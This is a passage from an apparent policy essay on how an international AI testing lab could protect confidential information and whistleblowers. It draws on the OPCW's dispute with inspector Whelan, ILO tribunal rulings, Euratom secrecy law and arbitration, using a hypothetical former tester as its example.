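Whelan's defence is strongest for the letters to Arias. Confidential information in a letter to the head of the organisation had hardly been disclosed to outsiders, even if Whelan should have sent it more securely. His defence is weaker for what came later. Al-Bab reports that in October 2019 Whelan used the name "Alex" to present his evidence to an invited panel in Brussels, and WikiLeaks published a series of documents over the following weeks. He could argue that he had tried the internal route first, but the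 OPCW could answer that its rules gave him no right to choose another.

The ILO tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 against Whelan, in a ruling that the peace-studies site TRANSCEND links as Judgment No. 5122. Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated* reports that the tribunal found the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges before punishing him. The tribunal awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs, though he had initially asked for €350,000. The judges did not rule on what happened in Douma, so Whelan's supporters overstate the judgment when they treat it as proof that the official findings were wrong.

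The OPCW spent about six years defending a sanction that had little practical effect, then lost it on procedural grounds. An AI lab in the same position should send the former employee a precise list of the alleged disclosures, with dates and recipients, and wait for a reply before deciding anything. If the list contains secrets, the former employee and their lawyer can read it in a secure room.

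The dispute also shows why the same person should not receive a critic's concerns, open the investigation and impose the sanction, as Arias did in Whelan's case. A lab could let former testers send classified concerns to an independent reviewer who can see the whole file. The reviewer could check whether the tester has missed later evidence and say so or, if the tester is right, tell the governing body without asking the managers who may have made the mistake.

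A former employee can't rely on the tribunal to provide this protection. In February 2025, the tribunal dismissed a retaliation claim by Francesco Zambon, a former World Health Organization official who had tried to report inappropriate conduct. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, which five other groups joined, expressed deep concern about the ruling.

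### What a treaty could add

Governments that created an international AI lab could give it stronger powers in the founding treaty. But those powers might not apply to Ruth if the United States stayed out of the treaty and she moved from Geneva to A's offices in California. This matters because most of the testers' future employers might be in a country outside the treaty.

The founding treaty could require member states to make disclosing the lab's secrets a crime. Article 194 of the Euratom Treaty, which created Europe's nuclear energy community, is a precedent, and it binds staff even after they leave. Each member state must treat a leak of protected Euratom information as a breach of its own secrecy laws, and must prosecute people within its jurisdiction when another member state or the Commission asks. An AI treaty should limit the offence to deliberate disclosure of listed secrets,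 such as model weights or an unfixed vulnerability, with an exception for reporting serious danger. The offence should not cover "using" half-remembered research, because that would be too vague.

If Ruth were a citizen of a member state, that country could charge her even though she disclosed the secret in California, but it would still have to get her back. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. Stealing B's training records would meet that test, but revealing the lab's test questions might not. Even without extradition, a warrant could stop her from visiting family or attending conferences in member states. If she were American, she could avoid most of these consequences by staying in the United States.

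The host state could pass its own law for the lab. If the lab were in Geneva, for example, Swiss police could then act if an employee copied files there, and a Swiss court could order her to hand over her laptop before she left the country. This would help most when the lab caught her early. Once she was in California, a Swiss order would work only if an American court were willing to enforce it, and she might have taken only what she remembered, which handing over a laptop would not recover.

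Member states could also waive immunity in advance for unauthorised disclosure, so the head of the lab could not block an embarrassing prosecution. The waiver should exclude official reports and protected warnings, because a government that disliked a finding could otherwise call it a leak and prosecute the tester.

The waiver would add little in California, since immunity doesn't normally cover what Ruth tells A after leaving. Her greater problem there might be too little immunity, because the United States would not be bound by a treaty it had not joined. B could then try to sue her in an American court over the critical report she wrote in Geneva. The lab should promise to pay for her defence in such cases.

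A dispute body could handle complaints from the companies and countries that supply a lab with confidential information. The OPCW has a Commission for the Settlement of Disputes Related to Confidentiality (OPCW, 2018), which considers breaches involving both a member state and the organisation under the confidentiality annex. It does not give the OPCW a court in which to pursue former inspectors.

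An AI version could let companies complain directly and order the lab to compensate them, which would partly make up for the lab's immunity. B could then recover some of its loss even if it could not pursue Ruth. But the body could not make her testify in California, and it could order A to open its records only if A had already agreed to this in return for access to the lab's testing.

Arbitration would give the lab a ruling it could enforce in the most countries. The lab cannot bring a claim against Ruth before an administrative tribunal, but a clause in her staff contract could let it bring one before a private arbitrator. More than 170 countries, including the United States, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. US courts could therefore enforce an award against Ruth even if the United States had not joined the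 AI treaty. The hearing would also be private, so the lab could describe B's secret without making it public.

American courts could still refuse to enforce an arbitration award that violated public policy. They would be more likely to enforce an order to repay money for a proven leak than an order to leave her job, particularly in California. The lab would also have to prove what she told A, which is usually difficult. To keep the process fair, the lab should pay the arbitrator's fees, cap what she can owe, and leave her free to take her own complaints to the tribunal.
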